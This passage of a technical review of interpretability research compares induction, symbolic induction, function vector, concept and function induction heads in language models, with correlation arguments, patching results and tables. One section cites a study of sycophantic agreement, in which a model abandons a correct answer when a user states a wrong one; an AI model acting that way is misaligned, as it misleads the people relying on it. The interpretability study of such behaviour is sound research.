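Yang and colleagues had already given each head in Llama-3.1 70B a symbolic induction score by patching its output at the final position. They added an induction score, averaged over four repeated random sequences, and an FV score. Then they computed the correlation coefficient *r* between the scores across all heads. An *r* of 1 means two scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises.

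Symbolic induction scores correlated with induction scores at *r* = 0.11 and with FV scores at *r* = 0.86. A linear relation therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation (*r*²) in the first case and 74% in the second. Yang and colleagues had reported similar correlations, 0.13 and 0.82, in the first version of their paper. They concluded that standard and symbolic induction use "disjoint sets of attention heads", while symbolic induction heads and FV heads are "essentially the same set".

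Yang and colleagues had reason to expect the match with FV heads, because both kinds sit in the middle layers, attend mainly to the last item of each example, and affect how well a model learns relations from examples. Todd and colleagues' method measures the effect of a head's output at the last token of the prompt. Yang and colleagues also computed FV scores at the third item of each example, where symbol abstraction heads operate. The table shows the correlations.

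| Where the FV score is measured | Symbol abstraction score | Symbolic induction score |
|---|---|---|
| Third item of each example | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Final position of the prompt | 0.06 | 0.86 |

Yang and colleagues infer that symbol abstraction heads first compute a function vector (FV) for each example, and that symbolic induction heads then combine these vectors across examples. The evidence for the first step is weaker, because a correlation of 0.47 accounts for only 22% of the variation, and the highest FV scores at the third items were roughly a fifth of the highest at the final position.

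The correlation of 0.86 also shows only that symbolic induction heads are the FV heads for identity rules, not that they are the FV heads for tasks in general. Yang and colleagues computed these FV scores on the identity rule task itself, with 50 prompts for ABA and 50 for ABB. Both scores come from the same task and the same position, and both depend on whether a head's output there carries the rule. They differ mainly in the prompt that receives the patch, which follows the other rule for the symbolic induction score and has examples with shuffled answers for the FV score. A high correlation is close to what one would expect from two such similar tests. By contrast, Todd and colleagues averaged each head's FV score in GPT-J over 18 tasks, such as antonyms and translation. Heads that carry "ABA" need not be the ones that carry "antonym", and symbolic induction scores were only modestly correlated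 between tasks.

### The top-ranked heads in twelve smaller models

Yin and Steinhardt studied seven models from EleutherAI's Pythia family, all four sizes of GPT-2, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. These models range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters and from 48 to 1,200 heads. All are smaller than the model in which Yang and colleagues compared the scores.

The FV scores came from 37 tasks that Todd and colleagues had used, with 100 prompts per task. Some of these tasks require an answer that is not in the prompt, such as a country's currency. Others require the model to pick the answer out of the prompt, such as the last item of a list or the one animal among several colours. Yin and Steinhardt used 26 of the 37 tasks to rank heads and held out the other 11 to test ablations. They added eight new tasks to the test set. Four were variations on existing tasks, and four required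 the model to track which attribute belongs to which entity.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores in each model to the 2% with the highest FV scores. The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the twelve models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The FV heads were also slightly deeper in the network on average. They concluded that the two kinds of head are mostly distinct, and speculated that FV heads might be deeper because they perform a more abstract computation.

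They then looked at how each set ranked on the other score. In most models, the top FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction scores, and the top induction heads were at a similar level for FV scores. Randomly chosen heads would average about the 50th percentile. Although the two sets barely overlap, a head from either set is far more likely than an ordinary head to score well on the other test.

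Finding no overlap in seven models is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some of the sets are tiny. The top 2% is a single head in the smallest Pythia model, which has 48 heads, and about three heads in three other models, which have 128 or 144. One shared head out of three would be an overlap of 33%, and no model had an overlap between 15% and 100%, so these four models must be among the seven with none. One or three heads are too few to show much about a whole population. The smallest Pythia model may not even have FV heads. Its FV scores are very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small for such heads to form. A cut-off at the top 2% selects some heads in any model, whether or not they do the job well.

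The remaining eight models have sets of about 8 to 24 heads, and the two sets overlap in five of these models. If the sets were unrelated, they would share 2% of their members on average, so an overlap of 5% to 15% is several times what chance would produce. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is one to three shared heads out of about 20.

There is better evidence that the top 2% is a meaningful set in the larger models. Yin and Steinhardt built function vectors from these heads and inserted them into prompts with shuffled answers. This recovered most of the accuracy that the models had with intact examples, except in Pythia 2.8B.

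An earlier study, *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), found a similar association in a larger model, the 66-billion-parameter OPT-66B. It ranked heads by their importance for a range of tasks. Heads that were important when the prompt contained examples generally had higher prefix-matching scores than heads that were important when it contained none. The study did not compute FV scores, so its results don't show whether those heads were useful because of their induction behaviour or something else they did.

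### How heads can be separate and correlated at once

A made-up model with 1,000 heads shows how "almost no overlap" and "correlated" can both be true. Its heads fall into five groups, and the FV scores are rescaled to make the numbers comparable.

| Number of heads | Induction score | FV score (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 880 | 0 | 0 |

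The 20 heads in the first row are the top 2% for induction, and the 20 in the second row are the top 2% for FV, so the sets share no heads. Yet each FV head has an induction score of 0.1, behind 60 heads and ahead of 920, which puts it at the 92nd percentile for induction. By symmetry, each induction head is at the 92nd percentile for FV. Both of Yin and Steinhardt's findings hold in this model.

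The overlap depends on the cut-off. If we take the top 8% instead of the top 2%, each set contains 80 heads and 40 of them are in both, an overlap of 50%. In real models, Yin and Steinhardt also found that the overlap grew as they included more heads, so their later ablations excluded heads that ranked high on both scores.

The correlation coefficient over all 1,000 heads is 0.11, the same figure that Yang and colleagues found for a different pair of scores. Leaving out the 880 heads that do neither job changes *r* to −0.66, so among the 120 active heads, a high score on one test tends to go with a low score on the other. The inactive heads hide this pattern because they score zero on both tests, which makes any head with even a little of both look like part of a rising trend. Yin and Steinhardt did not rely on the correlation over all heads because most heads score low on both tests, and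 used percentiles of the top heads instead.

A correlation of 0.11 does not prove that two sets are disjoint either. Suppose that each head scores either 0 or 1 on each test, and that 20 of the 1,000 heads score 1 on each. If the two sets share *k* heads, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{k/1000 - 0.02^2}{0.02 \times 0.98}$$

With no shared heads, *r* is −0.02. It is 0.08 with two and 0.13 with three, so a value of 0.11 would correspond to two or three shared heads out of 20. On the same assumptions, 0.86 corresponds to about 17.

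Real scores are continuous, so these counts do not carry over directly to Llama-3.1 70B. They do show that Yang and colleagues' evidence does not justify the word "disjoint". The correlation rules out that symbolic induction heads are, as a group, the same heads as the standard induction heads, but a few heads could still score high on both tests. Yang and colleagues plotted the two scores for every head but did not report how many scored high on both.

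### What two correlations say about a third

Together, the two studies might seem to show that FV heads are unrelated to induction heads, because symbolic induction heads are nearly the same as FV heads and are unrelated to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt's percentiles would then seem to contradict Yang and colleagues' correlations.

This argument fails because two correlations only set limits on the third. Call the three scores *S* (symbolic induction), *I* (induction) and *F* (function vector). The correlation between *I* and *F* must satisfy

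$$r_{SI}\,r_{SF} - \sqrt{(1-r_{SI}^2)(1-r_{SF}^2)} \;\le\; r_{IF} \;\le\; r_{SI}\,r_{SF} + \sqrt{(1-r_{SI}^2)(1-r_{SF}^2)}$$

With $r_{SI} = 0.11$ and $r_{SF} = 0.86$, the product is 0.095 and the square root is 0.507. The correlation between induction and FV scores in Llama-3.1 70B could therefore be anywhere from about −0.41 to 0.60. Yang and colleagues did not report this correlation.

The range is so wide because a correlation of 0.86 leaves 26% of the variation in FV scores unaccounted for, and induction scores could be related to that part. With $r_{SF}$ at 0.86, the sign of the third correlation would be certain only if $r_{SI}$ were above 0.51 or below −0.51. The results of Yang and colleagues are therefore compatible with a moderate association between induction and FV heads, like the one Yin and Steinhardt found. They cannot confirm it, because Yang and colleagues used a different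 model and computed FV scores on a different task.

### Literal matching on the caret

Even a complete set of correlations would leave it unclear what the scores measure. In the identity rule prompt "iac ^ ilege ^ iac / ptest ^ yi ^ ptest / ks ^ ixe ^", where slashes mark line breaks, literal matching on the last caret leads to the third items of the complete lines, just as symbolic induction does. The table compares three mechanisms that could determine where a head attends.

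| What the head looks for | Where it attends | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Any token that follows a caret | ilege, iac, yi, ptest, ixe | those tokens |
| A token that follows a caret with another caret two places before it | iac, ptest | those tokens |
| The same place in earlier lines | iac, ptest | the role A |

The head in the first row is a standard induction head. If it divides its attention evenly among its five targets, 40% goes to the third items. The head in the second row also matches literal tokens, but it uses a longer context. In this prompt, only the second caret of a line has another caret two places before it, so this head attends to exactly the same items as the symbolic induction head in the third row. Attention patterns alone therefore cannot distinguish these two heads. Yang and colleagues' finding that the queries and keys represent position in the line does not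 distinguish them either, because the arrangement of carets determines that position.

The original evidence for abstract induction had the same problem. The 2024 study *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* points out that Olsson and colleagues saw heads attend to earlier instances of the correct label in a classification example, but did not test the idea experimentally.

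A head's output can distinguish the cases, and Yang and colleagues' patching test measures that output. In their test, the ABB prompt that supplies the patch and the ABA prompt that receives it have the same third items. A head of the second type copies "iac" and "ptest" in both prompts, so patching its output changes nothing and its symbolic induction score should be about zero.

In the last line, the token after the first caret is "ixe" in the ABA prompt and "ks" in the ABB prompt. Patching a standard induction head's output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt raises "ks" and lowers "ixe", which gives a negative score. Patching in the other direction gives a positive score of about the same size. Yang and colleagues averaged over both directions, so the two effects should roughly cancel. A head that only copies tokens should not pass their test, while one that writes a role should.

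The induction score does not provide a similar check, because it measures only where a head attends. It also uses a string of random tokens, with no lines, separators or repeated rule, so a head that locates its target by position in a line should score low regardless of what it outputs. A weak correlation between the two scores therefore follows partly from the design of the tests.

The induction score still gives some information about how symbolic induction heads work. In a repeated random sequence, the tokens two places back match as well as the tokens one place back, so a head that matches literally with a longer context should score high. If most symbolic induction heads worked this way, the correlation would probably be well above 0.11. However, some heads could match literally only on separators, such as carets and line breaks, and these would score low on random words. Using a new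 random separator in each gap would prevent this matching and show whether the heads still find the third items.

### Attending without copying

Olsson and colleagues' definition requires an induction head to copy as well as attend. Yang and colleagues and Yin and Steinhardt both used only the prefix-matching score, which measures only attention. The "induction heads" in both comparisons therefore have the right attention pattern but may not copy.

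In their models, Olsson and colleagues found that heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, especially at the highest prefix-matching scores. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, a 2025 study, compared a similar attention score with a causal measure of copying and found a significant correlation with a lot of scatter. Attention scores are therefore a reasonable guide to copying across many heads, but they don't reliably predict how much a particular head copies.

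Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used a stricter definition. They were studying why a model abandons a correct answer when the user states a wrong one, and had found a small set of early heads that carry the user's opinion. Because the user often names the wrong answer, these heads might have been ordinary induction heads copying it. To check this, the researchers measured both halves of the definition for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

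They measured prefix matching on repeated random sequences, as usual. For copying, they calculated how much each head's output at a position in the second half of the sequence directly raised the score of the correct next token, compared with 512 random tokens that did not appear in the sequence. They counted a head as an induction head only if it was above the 95th percentile on both measures. Seven heads qualified. None of the ten strongest opinion heads did, and all ten had copying scores of about zero.

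About 51 of the 1,024 heads are above the 95th percentile for prefix matching, and seven of these are also above the 95th percentile for copying. That is more than the two or three expected by chance if the measures were unrelated, but most heads that pass the prefix-matching test at this level still fail the copying test. The copying measure records only a head's direct effect on the output, so a head that passes a copied token to later layers for further processing could score low.

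Requiring both measures would probably make standard and symbolic induction heads look more separate than they did in Yang and colleagues' comparison, but part of that separation would come from the definition. A head that attends like an induction head but writes a role would fail the copying test, so it would not count as a standard induction head even though it has the attention half of the mechanism. These heads matter most for deciding whether the two kinds are related.

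Chen and colleagues also tested the content of an opinion head's output directly, by patching its output on one question into an unrelated question. If the output contained the answer itself, the first question's wrong answer should become more likely in the second. The effect was only about a fifth as large as for heads that retrieve answers. The researchers concluded that opinion heads mainly carry a reference to an answer, which later heads use to look up the answer in the prompt. This reference is similar to the pointer that Yang and colleagues describe. Comparing attention scores could not have shown this, because they don't measure the content of a head's output.

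The correlations and overlaps are good evidence that different heads score highest on the different tests, but much weaker evidence that those heads have different functions. The forum post *Some common confusion about induction heads* warns against assuming that a head that meets the behavioural definition also meets the mechanistic one. The same caution applies to low scores, which don't show that a head lacks the mechanism. If Olsson and colleagues were right that what a head matches may depend on what earlier layers supply, two heads at different depths could run the same matching procedure and score very differently, because the deeper one would have information about roles and the shallower one only about words. The slightly greater depth of FV heads fits this possibility as well as it fits a separate mechanism.

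## Heads that copy words, relations or functions

Some attention heads carry forward the meaning of a word, or an operation such as "add one", from earlier in the prompt. They resemble standard induction heads in carrying something forward, but they are neither standard nor symbolic induction heads. If models have many such heads, two categories are too few. Jie Ren and colleagues reported an early case in 2024, which they called "semantic induction heads". According to *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, these encode syntactic and semantic relations. Later studies measured more closely what such heads carry and what a model loses without them.

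### Copying the meaning of a word

Translation is hard for a head that copies one token at a time, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* looks for heads that copy a whole word at once and calls them concept induction heads.

They used names and words that a model splits into several tokens. "Waxwing", for example, becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt contained a string of random tokens followed by the word, then the same random tokens again, then "w". In a corrupted version, other tokens replaced the whole first half, so the model had nothing to copy. The researchers then took one head's output at the last random token, just before "w", from the intact prompt and patched it into the corrupted one. They measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" one step later:

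$$S_{\mathrm{concept}}(a) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \Big( P(c_2 \mid \tilde{p},\ a := a_{\mathrm{intact}}) - P(c_2 \mid \tilde{p}) \Big)$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the corrupted prompt, $c_2$ is the second token of the word *c*, and *C* is a set of 1,024 names. A head that copies only the next token can help predict "w" but shouldn't help predict "ax", so a head that helps predict "ax" before "w" has appeared probably copies the whole word. For comparison, the researchers computed a token copying score, which uses random tokens in place of the word and measures the gain for the next token.

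Every head in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, OLMo-2 7B and Pythia 6.9B was scored for concept copying and for token copying. The two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3 and negatively correlated in the other three models. Concept heads were mostly in early-to-middle layers, while token heads were more spread out and more often in late layers. Some heads also raised the probability of the second token of a random string, but the largest of these effects were at most a third as large as those for real names, so the concept heads do not simply copy lists of tokens.

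The token heads and concept heads also attend to different tokens. When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attend to "window" and the concept heads attend to "ane". Earlier research found that models tend to gather the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token. A few heads attend to both tokens, and the researchers suggest that these heads copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a word.

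The individual scores are very small. The strongest concept head in Llama-2 7B raised the probability of the second token by 0.11 percentage points, and the next strongest raised it by only about a tenth as much. Removing the heads in groups provides better evidence.

For that test, the researchers gave the models a numbered list of ten words, then a matching list of their translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised forms or exact copies, with the last entry missing. In Llama-2 7B, ablating the concept heads by replacing their outputs with their averages damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not the copying of nonsense tokens. Ablating the token heads destroyed nonsense copying but spared the tasks that depend on meaning. The models could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, presumably because either set of heads can do it.

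The separation was less clear elsewhere. Ablating concept heads also damaged nonsense copying in OLMo-2, and ablating token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms in Pythia. The researchers had no good explanation for the Pythia result, but noted that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, against at least 2 trillion for the other models, so its two functions may not have fully separated. In Llama-2, the effect was also weaker for single-token words, where copying a word is nearly the same as copying a token.

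### Paraphrasing instead of copying

The researchers ablated the 32 strongest token heads in Llama-2 7B and asked it to repeat a sentence from Nabokov. The model kept the meaning but changed the wording. The phrase "my comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", and "borrowing a kind of opalescent light from my poet's fiery orb" became "borrowing from his fiery orb a kind of opalescent light". Llama-3 8B, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote a one-line expression that does the same thing.

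The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain injury. One patient read "canary" as "parrot", which suggests that he could access the meaning of a written word without its sound or spelling.

The paraphrases are selected examples, and the researchers don't report how often they occur. They ablated 32 heads because that number disturbs the wording without stopping the copying altogether, though for Pythia they had to use 16. When they asked models with 32 token heads ablated to continue copying a word list freely, Llama-3 copied the words without their numbers, Llama-2 wrote sentences containing some of them, and OLMo-2 and Pythia copied none. The remaining heads can preserve meaning in some contexts, but they don't reliably replace token induction.

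Concept induction heads make part of the 2022 idea of "fuzzy" induction testable. Olsson and colleagues had seen one head attend to the right words during translation, and these experiments show that translation gets worse when similar heads are removed. But this fuzzy copying isn't symbolic induction. A concept head carries the meaning that "waxwing" shares with its Russian equivalent, so it abstracts away from the wording but not from the particular thing mentioned. A symbolic induction head is supposed to abstract away from the thing itself and carry only its place in a pattern. Heads can therefore be abstract in at least two ways, and a single scale from literal to abstract would hide this difference.

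### What to say and how to say it

Translation also needs a representation of the task, which FV heads supply. Some evidence suggests that concept heads and FV heads are related. In both Llama models, the strongest concept head was also the strongest FV head by a large margin, and across all heads, concept and FV scores had a weak positive correlation in every model.

To test whether the heads nevertheless do different jobs, the researchers patched their outputs between translation prompts. In one prompt, Llama-2 7B had to translate a Spanish word into Italian, and in another it had to translate a Japanese word into Chinese. When the researchers moved the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from the Spanish prompt into the Japanese one, the model often still answered in Chinese but with the meaning of the Spanish word. For example, if the Spanish word meant "child", the model answered with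 the Chinese word for "child".

FV heads had the opposite effect. When the researchers moved the heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. However, the same operation failed to switch the output from Chinese to Italian.

Ablation alone would not have shown this difference, because removing either the FV heads or the concept heads damages performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. These tasks require information about both which word to express and what to do with it. The patching results are therefore better evidence that the two sets of heads have separate functions.

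Individual heads can still have more than one of these roles. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) lists the ten heads in Llama-2 7B with the largest FV scores, positive or negative, that Todd and colleagues measured. The list includes the head that ranks first for concept copying and, if both studies number the heads in the same way, the head that ranks third for token copying. The model has 1,024 heads, so a top-three token copier is unlikely to be among these ten by chance. This overlap is also more informative than the overlaps in attention scores, because both rankings measure what a head's output does.

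### Function induction

A model can copy a word, or its meaning, only if the prompt contains it. Ye and colleagues studied a task where the model has to infer an operation instead. They showed models "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", then asked what follows "3+3=". Ordinary arithmetic gives 6, but the pattern gives 7. All six models they tested learned this "off-by-one addition" from examples and improved with more of them, even though the researchers had excluded prompts in which the right answer was also the answer to an earlier sum.

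They analysed Gemma-2 9B in detail with path patching, a narrower form of activation patching in which the change reaches only a chosen later component. They replaced one head's output in an off-by-one prompt with its output from the matching prompt of correct sums, and measured how far the model moved from 7 back towards 6. Three groups of heads mattered:

- Eight previous-token heads attend from each example's answer to the equals sign just before it. By the time the model reaches that sign it has already drafted the ordinary sum, so on Ye and colleagues' hypothesis these heads register the gap between the draft, 2, and the answer shown, 3.
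- Six function induction heads attend from the last equals sign to the answers of the earlier sums and write the "+1" into the residual stream.
- Four consolidation heads in the last two layers appear to weigh the ordinary answer against the shifted one. Ye and colleagues are less sure of their role.

With 16 examples, the intact model got 86% of the problems right. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with their outputs on ordinary addition, the model got none right and gave the ordinary sum every time. Setting the six heads' outputs to zero, or to their average on ordinary addition, had the same effect. Replacing the outputs of six random heads changed little.

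The arrangement resembles the induction circuit in that a previous-token head feeds a later head that attends back to the example. But in the standard circuit, the previous-token head supplies the later head's key and so determines where it attends, whereas Ye and colleagues traced their connection to the later heads' values, which determine what those heads write. Their result does not explain how the function induction heads find the earlier answers, which is the step that gives induction its name. They did, however, trace a connection between two groups of heads, which nobody has done for symbolic induction.

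No single head carries the whole function. The researchers tested each head by adding its output to a plain prompt such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3. One head promoted the next number, another promoted every digit larger than the input, and others suppressed the input itself or the number below it. Only the sum of nine heads, the original six and three weaker ones, gave a clean "+1". If "+1" is a variable that the model computes with, it is spread over many heads, and patching any one of them would reveal only part of it.

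### Reuse in other tasks

The same heads helped with other tasks that involve a shift. Ye and colleagues tested addition that is off by two, a cipher that shifts each letter forward two places, and multiple-choice questions where the examples always give the letter after the correct one. Ablating the six heads lowered accuracy on all of these, to 36% on the cipher and 12% on the multiple-choice questions. Ablating the three weaker heads as well brought both to about zero.

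Base-8 addition is a more natural test because it wasn't designed to trick a model. In base 8, the number after 7 is written 10, so 13 + 35 is 50, not 48 as in decimal. The base-8 answer is the decimal answer plus 2 when the last digits carry, and the same as the decimal answer when they don't. The table shows how Gemma-2 9B did on 100 problems of each type after 32 examples.

| Type of problem | Example in base 8 | Decimal answer | Adjusted correctly |
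|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 60 + 16 = 76 | 76 | 93 |
| Carry, both digits differ from decimal | 13 + 35 = 50 | 48 | 16 |
| Carry, only the last digit differs | 25 + 16 = 43 | 41 | 14 |

With the function induction heads ablated, the model gave the decimal answer every time, so these heads account for the few adjustments it makes. Even with the heads intact, it mostly fails to adjust when it should, and occasionally adjusts when it shouldn't. The heads can induce "add 2", but base-8 addition requires "add 2 if the last digits carry". Ye and colleagues conclude that the model may be unable to induce both an operation and the condition for applying it. The heads provide a shift that several tasks can use, which is much narrower than a general ability to infer rules.

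Function induction heads look like FV heads, since they write an operation inferred from examples. Ye and colleagues repeated the analysis in Llama-2 7B and found six function induction heads, all in the last three layers. None of them is among Todd and colleagues' ten FV heads, which all lie before layer 20. The lack of overlap alone proves little, because random sets of six and ten heads out of 1,024 would rarely share a member, but the difference in depth is more informative. Ye and colleagues suggest that function induction is a form of the FV mechanism that occurs late because the model must finish the ordinary sum before it can change it. On that view, which heads count as FV heads depends on the tasks used to find them. Todd and colleagues used single-step tasks such as antonyms, which would not have revealed heads that act only on the second step.

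### The same relation in different formats

Comparing prompts for the same relation gives a further reason to doubt that FV heads are one kind. Opiełka and colleagues took seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms, categories and plurals, and wrote 50 prompts for each in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They then searched for heads whose outputs depend on the relation but not the format.

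To rank the heads, they used representational similarity analysis, as Yang and colleagues had. The heads whose outputs best grouped the prompts by relation are the concept vector heads, and the sum of their outputs is a concept vector. (Despite the similar name, these are not the concept induction heads that copy words. A concept vector represents a relation such as "antonym".)

In Llama-3.1 70B, function vectors clustered by format, while concept vectors clustered by relation, with some trace of the format. Multiple-choice prompts produced almost the same function vector whatever the relation. To check whether this was because the answer is always a letter, Opiełka and colleagues used multiple-choice prompts that ask for the word itself, and the function vectors still clustered by format.

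The two sets of heads lie at similar depths and barely overlap at the top of the rankings, but further down they overlap more than expected by chance. In Llama-3.1 8B, the top 100 heads on each measure have 28 in common, compared with about 10 for random sets. In the 70-billion-parameter model they have 6 in common, compared with about 2. Standard induction heads and function vector (FV) heads showed the same pattern.

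To find out what the vectors do, the researchers built prompts that mixed antonyms with English-to-French translation and ended with an English word. After "salty", Llama-3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The researchers then added antonym vectors taken from each of the three formats. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

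| Format that supplied the antonym vector | With the function vector | With the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for sweet. So the function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards a French antonym, and the one from multiple-choice prompts pushed it towards the bracket that precedes an answer letter. The concept vector had much the same effect whichever prompts it came from. In another test, with Spanish prompts, concept vectors from English prompts pushed the model towards the Spanish antonym, which suggests that they strengthen the relation while the context determines the language.

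Concept vectors nevertheless had little effect in prompts without examples, and activation patching did not find their heads, even when the researchers patched activations from one format into another. Patching across formats again identified some of the leading function vector (FV) heads. A head's average output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer in open-ended English prompts by as much as 0.23. Later layers can evidently get some of the same information from function vectors from different formats, even though those vectors may point in nearly unrelated directions.

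Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations. The concept vector heads might detect the relation, which the FV heads then apply. Or the concept vector heads might be a backup that the model ordinarily hardly uses. The first explanation fits an earlier preprint, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), which found that a concept vector could represent the correct relation even when the model answered wrongly. A direct test would be to disable the concept vector heads and see whether the function vectors lose their information about the relation.

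In the same preprint, the researchers found no representation of "previous" or "next" that held across tasks. This matters for symbolic induction because these relations are closer to the positions in an ABA pattern than antonyms are. But the tasks may not share a concept, and a model could handle them well without representing them alike. In one task, "next" meant the following item in a known series, such as Tuesday after Monday, while in another it meant the item to the right of an asterisk in an arbitrary string.

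### Heads that work against the answer

FV heads might also differ in whether they help. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, examined three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt gave four pairs of numbers, each labeled A or B, and the model had to label a fifth. The hidden rule was either a comparison, such as labeling a pair A if its sum exceeds 7, or a test of whether the sum is divisible by a given number.

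Wang started with heads whose direct effect on the scores of A and B depends on the labels in the examples. Wang then changed the rule while keeping the final pair the same, and measured how much of the resulting change in the answer passed directly through each head. A head that accounts for at least 5% of the change is a "writer" if it pushes in the right direction and a "canceller" if it pushes in the wrong one. Across the two tasks and three models there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it had a role in both tasks.

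These roles held up on 500 new prompts for each model and task. Setting the cancellers to zero improved accuracy in all six cases, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, and setting the writers to zero reduced it. In the smallest model, on the comparison task, removing the writers lowered the correct label's log-probability relative to the other label's by 0.25 nats, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both barely changed it, so ablating the whole group at once would make these heads seem unimportant.

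However, the models could barely do the tasks. Their accuracy before ablation was between 54.6% and 60.8%, where guessing gives 50%. The divisibility results are especially hard to interpret. If every pair of numbers is equally likely, "not divisible" is the right answer about 71% of the time. Replacing both groups with their averages raised the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on this task from 54.6% to 67.4%, and replacing the writers alone also raised it. The model may just have answered "not divisible" more often.

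It's also uncertain whether these are FV heads. Wang calls them candidates and says their overlap with the usual FV heads hasn't been established. There are two reasons to expect a mismatch. Todd and colleagues rank heads by how much each one restores the right answer, so a head that consistently makes that answer less likely would rank at the bottom. And Wang selected heads by their direct effect on the answer, whereas function vectors seem to work mostly by triggering computation in later layers.

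A head's role can also change with the task. In the smallest model, the group of heads that acted as cancellers in the comparison task supported the right answer on antonyms, where removing them lowered that answer's logit by 1.56. On country capitals, the same group again opposed the right answer. The label "canceller" therefore describes what a head does in a particular task.

### Whether FV heads carry abstract variables

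Symbolic induction scores closely match FV scores on identity rules, and Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that FV heads work with abstract variables. Both doubts about FV heads narrow that claim, in different ways.

The format results limit how abstract the variables can be, because a function vector for antonyms works across different words but not across layouts and languages. A vector that means roughly "antonym, as a multiple-choice answer" can still work like a variable within that format if later layers respond to it correctly, but it is not a general symbol that the model reuses wherever the relation occurs.

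Opiełka and colleagues also argue that concept vectors meet Yang and colleagues' two conditions for symbolic processing, while function vectors do not. The conditions are that a representation stays the same when the content changes, and that it points to content stored elsewhere. But Opiełka and colleagues use "content" in a different sense, because they changed the format, whereas Yang and colleagues changed the tokens. The French fragments and brackets show that function vectors carry details of the expected output, but not that they contain the particular answer. Another drawback of preferring concept vectors is that the more invariant heads have little demonstrated influence on behaviour. If a symbol has to be both abstract and used by the model, neither set of heads clearly qualifies across formats.

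Cancellers read the examples but push against the correct answer. This does not fit the three-step account, in which a head that represents the right role and passes it on should help the model. A canceller might carry correct information that later layers use to restrain an overconfident prediction. But the answer in Wang's tasks is always the letter A or B, so the experiment cannot distinguish a head that writes a role from one that writes a letter. The experiment does show that sensitivity to the examples is not enough to establish that a head carries a useful variable. The strongly negative correlation between synonym and antonym scores in Yang and colleagues' verbal analogies supports the same conclusion.

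"FV head" is best understood as a label for any head that passes a particular test. Some of these heads may carry the language of the answer, and others a relation mixed with its format. Symbolic induction heads that pass may carry a role or rule that holds across tokens. The table groups heads by what researchers have measured.

| Kind of head | What it attends to or matches on | What it writes | What breaks without it |
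|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction | The token after an earlier occurrence of the current one | That token | Copying of nonsense strings and exact wording |
| Concept induction | The end of the word to be copied | The word's meaning, in no particular language | Translation, synonyms and antonyms |
| Symbolic induction | The same place in earlier examples | The role of the next item, or the rule | Identity rules |
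| FV | Mainly the answers in the examples | The task, mixed with format and output language | Translation, synonyms and antonyms |
| Function induction | The answers to earlier sums | Part of an operation such as "+1" | Off-by-one addition and other shifts |
| Concept vector | Not established | The relation, largely independent of format | Not established |
| Writer (candidate FV head) | Mainly the labels in the examples | Support for the right label | The right label loses probability |
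| Canceller (candidate FV head) | Labels, and separators more than writers do | Opposition to the right label | Nothing on the rule tasks, where accuracy rises, but antonyms can suffer |

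## What happens when heads are disabled in trained models

Disabling a head, or ablating it, tests whether a model depends on it, and the results for induction heads conflict. In early experiments, ablating induction heads greatly reduced how much models learned from context. Yin and Steinhardt later found that in larger models, ablating them hardly affects few-shot accuracy as long as the strongest function vector (FV) heads stay active.

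### The early case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations while following their 34 models through training. By their own rating, they had strong evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small attention-only models, but only medium evidence for small models with MLPs and for large models. They measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, so these ratings do not cover whether a model without induction heads can still learn a task from examples.

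In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova instead measured few-shot accuracy in two larger models, Llama-3 8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They disabled the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores by replacing each head's output with its average over English sentences. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

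In the letter tasks, the prompt contained short strings labelled "Foo" if they followed a pattern and "Bar" if they were random. The patterns were repetition (Q A Q A), recursion (V D D D) and centre-embedding (X B V B X). In another task, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". None of the examples contained a word from the pair the model had to label, so the model had to match categories instead of words. The table gives percentage accuracy after ten examples, where guessing gives 50%.

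| Model and task | Intact | Top 3% of induction heads disabled | Random 3% disabled | Induction attention blocked in the top 3% |
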